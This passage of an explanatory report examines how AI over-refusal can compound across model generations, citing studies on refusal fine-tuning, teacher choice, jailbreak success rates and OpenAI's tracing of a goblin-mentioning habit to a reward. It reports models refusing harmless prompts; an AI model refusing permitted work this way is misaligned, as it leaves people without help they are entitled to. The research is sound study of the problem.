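| Explanation before refusal | Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 3% |
| Reason only | Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only | Mistral 7B | 0% | 6% |

The biggest increases in unsafe replies are about six percentage points, while the improvements on harmless prompts were mostly 20 points or more. Some of the increases are based on very few replies. Alongside the 100 harmless prompts, Zhang, Loye and colleagues tried 50 harmful questions with three methods of attack, and unsafe replies rose from two or three in 150 to between six and 11. Before any safety training, the rate of unsafe replies was 63 per cent. Training on reasons alone did no worse than training on ordinary refusals on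 four tougher tests, most of them built around jailbreaks. The average rate of harmful compliance was 20 per cent for Llama and 15 per cent for Mistral, compared with 21 and 16 per cent after training on ordinary refusals.

The objection is therefore too strong as a general claim, though some remedies do have drawbacks. A rise from 0 to 6 per cent may be acceptable for requests to write insults but not for requests about weapons. Training on harmless prompts can also reduce safety more than these figures suggest. López-Ávila and colleagues lost most of the wider safety benefit this way after teaching Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation.

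Fixes applied only while the model is answering carry a similar risk. Yuan, Nie and colleagues identified the words that triggered refusals, then told the model to ignore them, rephrased the prompt or reduced the model's attention to them. All three methods improved compliance with safe prompts in four Llama models. But a word like "bomb" is sometimes the best evidence that a request is harmful, and the team warns that these methods may weaken safety.

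These fixes do not change the model's weights, so they would not carry over to a later model by themselves. A developer could use them to collect better answers to harmless prompts and train the next model on those answers, but the team did not try this.

### Carrying a fix into the next generation

Nobody in these studies trained a new model on the outputs of a repaired one, but the simple model of the loop gives a rough idea of what might happen. In its runaway example, training multiplies the over-refusal rate in the training data by 2.2. A fix that removed 36 per cent of each model's over-refusals, about what the FalseReject examples did for Llama 3 8B on OR-Bench, would hold the over-refusal rate steady at about 2.4 per cent if it were applied in every generation. If it were applied only once, when the rate had reached 5 per cent, the rate would fall to 3.2 per cent and pass 5 per cent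 again two generations later.

A modest fix could be enough to keep over-caution from compounding if developers repeat it for each model generation. Datasets and written rules are easy to reuse, although harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones may become less useful as models improve if they were chosen because older models refused them.

Other remedies act on what passes between models. Most of the evidence for them comes from traits other than over-refusal.

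Researchers have tested **restarting from the initial weights** over several generations, but not on over-refusal. Restarting mostly stopped traits from growing in the preference training by Roe and colleagues, but it did not reliably stop gender bias.

**Keeping human-written data** in the training set has also been tested over several generations, though not for over-refusal. In theory, a fixed share of human data limits the drift. But the starting data has to be free of the problem, and balancing it isn't always enough. Proskurina and colleagues balanced their human-written biographies because some professions were far more common in the full collection, but the gender gap still grew when models trained on synthetic versions.

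**Collecting more outputs in each round.** Roe and colleagues found that a mystical tone and misalignment grew in Qwen3-32B when they collected 30 documents per round, but stayed level or faded when they collected 50. A larger sample should protect against traits growing by chance, but not against a judge that prefers cautious replies. The experiment covered several generations but did not test refusal.

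*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) compares four remedies for gender bias over three generations of instruction data written by Gemma 2 2B. One was contrastive augmentation, which broadly means adding examples that contrast with those already in the data. The same design would suit over-refusal if the added examples were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

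**Using several teachers.** Mixing teachers should dilute one model's excess caution, but Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment covered only one step and did not measure over-refusal.

Meta rebalanced how often stock apologies appeared in Llama 3's fine-tuning data. *Refuse without Refusal* directly tests how a related change affects over-refusal, but only in one generation. Replacing a single refusal sentence with 15 different ones raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 39 to 55 per cent, still well below the 71 per cent reached with no refusal sentence at all.

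Part of the harm seems to come from repeating the same opening rather than from the apology. When every reason in the safety data began with "Thank you for asking!", compliance was only 44 per cent. A model can learn to give a fixed opening whenever a prompt contains an alarming word, and then continue as responses with that opening usually did in training.

Another test from the same work shows how closely a refusal can become tied to one word. The safety replies included a refusal sentence only if the prompt contained "shoot", as about 51 of the 256 prompts did. Compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts fell from 88 to 72 per cent. Compliance hardly changed for prompts about drugs, killing and stealing, though it also fell for those about money. A developer could check an inherited dataset for this problem by finding the words that appear most often in prompts whose replies open with a refusal.

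The obvious precaution is to test a candidate teacher on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones before training on its replies. The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Loye and colleagues, who measured over-refusal in students after one generation. They trained the same model on safety examples that different teachers wrote under three styles of instruction.

| Instructions to the teacher | Teacher | Student refused safe prompts | Successful attacks |
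|---|---|---|---|
| Default | DeepSeek R1 | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| Default | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 30.0% |
| Firm refusals | DeepSeek R1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Firm refusals | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Short reasoning | GPT-4o | 12.0% | 7.3% |
| Short reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The choice of teacher changed over-refusal by 4 to 7 percentage points, or six to ten refusals on 150 test prompts, so the smallest differences could be chance. More caution did not always make the student safer. Under the instructions for firm refusals, Gemini's student refused more harmless prompts than R1's and also gave in to more attacks.

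The teacher's instructions also affected the student. Under the firm version, which told the teacher to begin every refusal with "Sorry", R1's student refused more safe prompts than under the default, though it also became much safer. A teacher that seems well balanced under its usual settings might therefore write over-cautious data under a developer's special instructions, so the teacher should be tested with the same instructions used to produce the real data. The student would still be worth testing afterwards, because a hidden trait might go undetected in the teacher's test and remain after any filtering of the text.

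### How OpenAI handled the goblin habit

Tracing a habit to its source has had one well-documented trial across commercial models, but the habit was mentioning goblins rather than refusing. Once OpenAI had traced the habit to the Nerdy personality, it acted on several parts of the process:

1. In March 2026 it retired the personality, and goblin mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking.
2. It removed the reward that favoured creature words.
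3. It filtered examples containing those words out of the training data.
4. It added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit.

OpenAI needed the prompt instruction because GPT-5.5 had already begun training when the company found the cause. Employees who tested the model in Codex immediately noticed how often it mentioned goblins. The instruction suppressed these mentions but did not remove the tendency from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users switch the instruction off. If a developer collected training data from such a model without the instruction, the tendency could again pass to another model.

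The same delay could affect over-caution. Users might complain about a model's warnings after its successor has begun training on its replies. The developer could correct the data for later models, but would have to rely on a prompt or further training to correct the successor. Starting an audit at the first small rise in over-caution would help, though OpenAI's experience shows that a small rise is easy to dismiss.

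OpenAI's way of finding the faulty reward would transfer fairly well. A developer could take replies to the same harmless prompt, some with an unnecessary warning and some without, and calculate for each reward

$$u = \bar r_{\text{warning}} - \bar r_{\text{no warning}}$$

where each r̄ is the average score of that group. If u is positive across many prompts, the reward favours hedging. The replies should be about equally good otherwise, or the difference might reflect the quality of the answers.

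Cleaning the data would be harder because someone would have to judge each warning against its prompt. If an earlier model did the judging, its caution could affect what stays.

OpenAI's April 2026 account gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the clean-up. The fall in GPT-5.4 Thinking came after OpenAI retired a personality, not after a change in training. It is still unclear how well the new reward and filtered data worked, even for a habit as easy to spot as this one.
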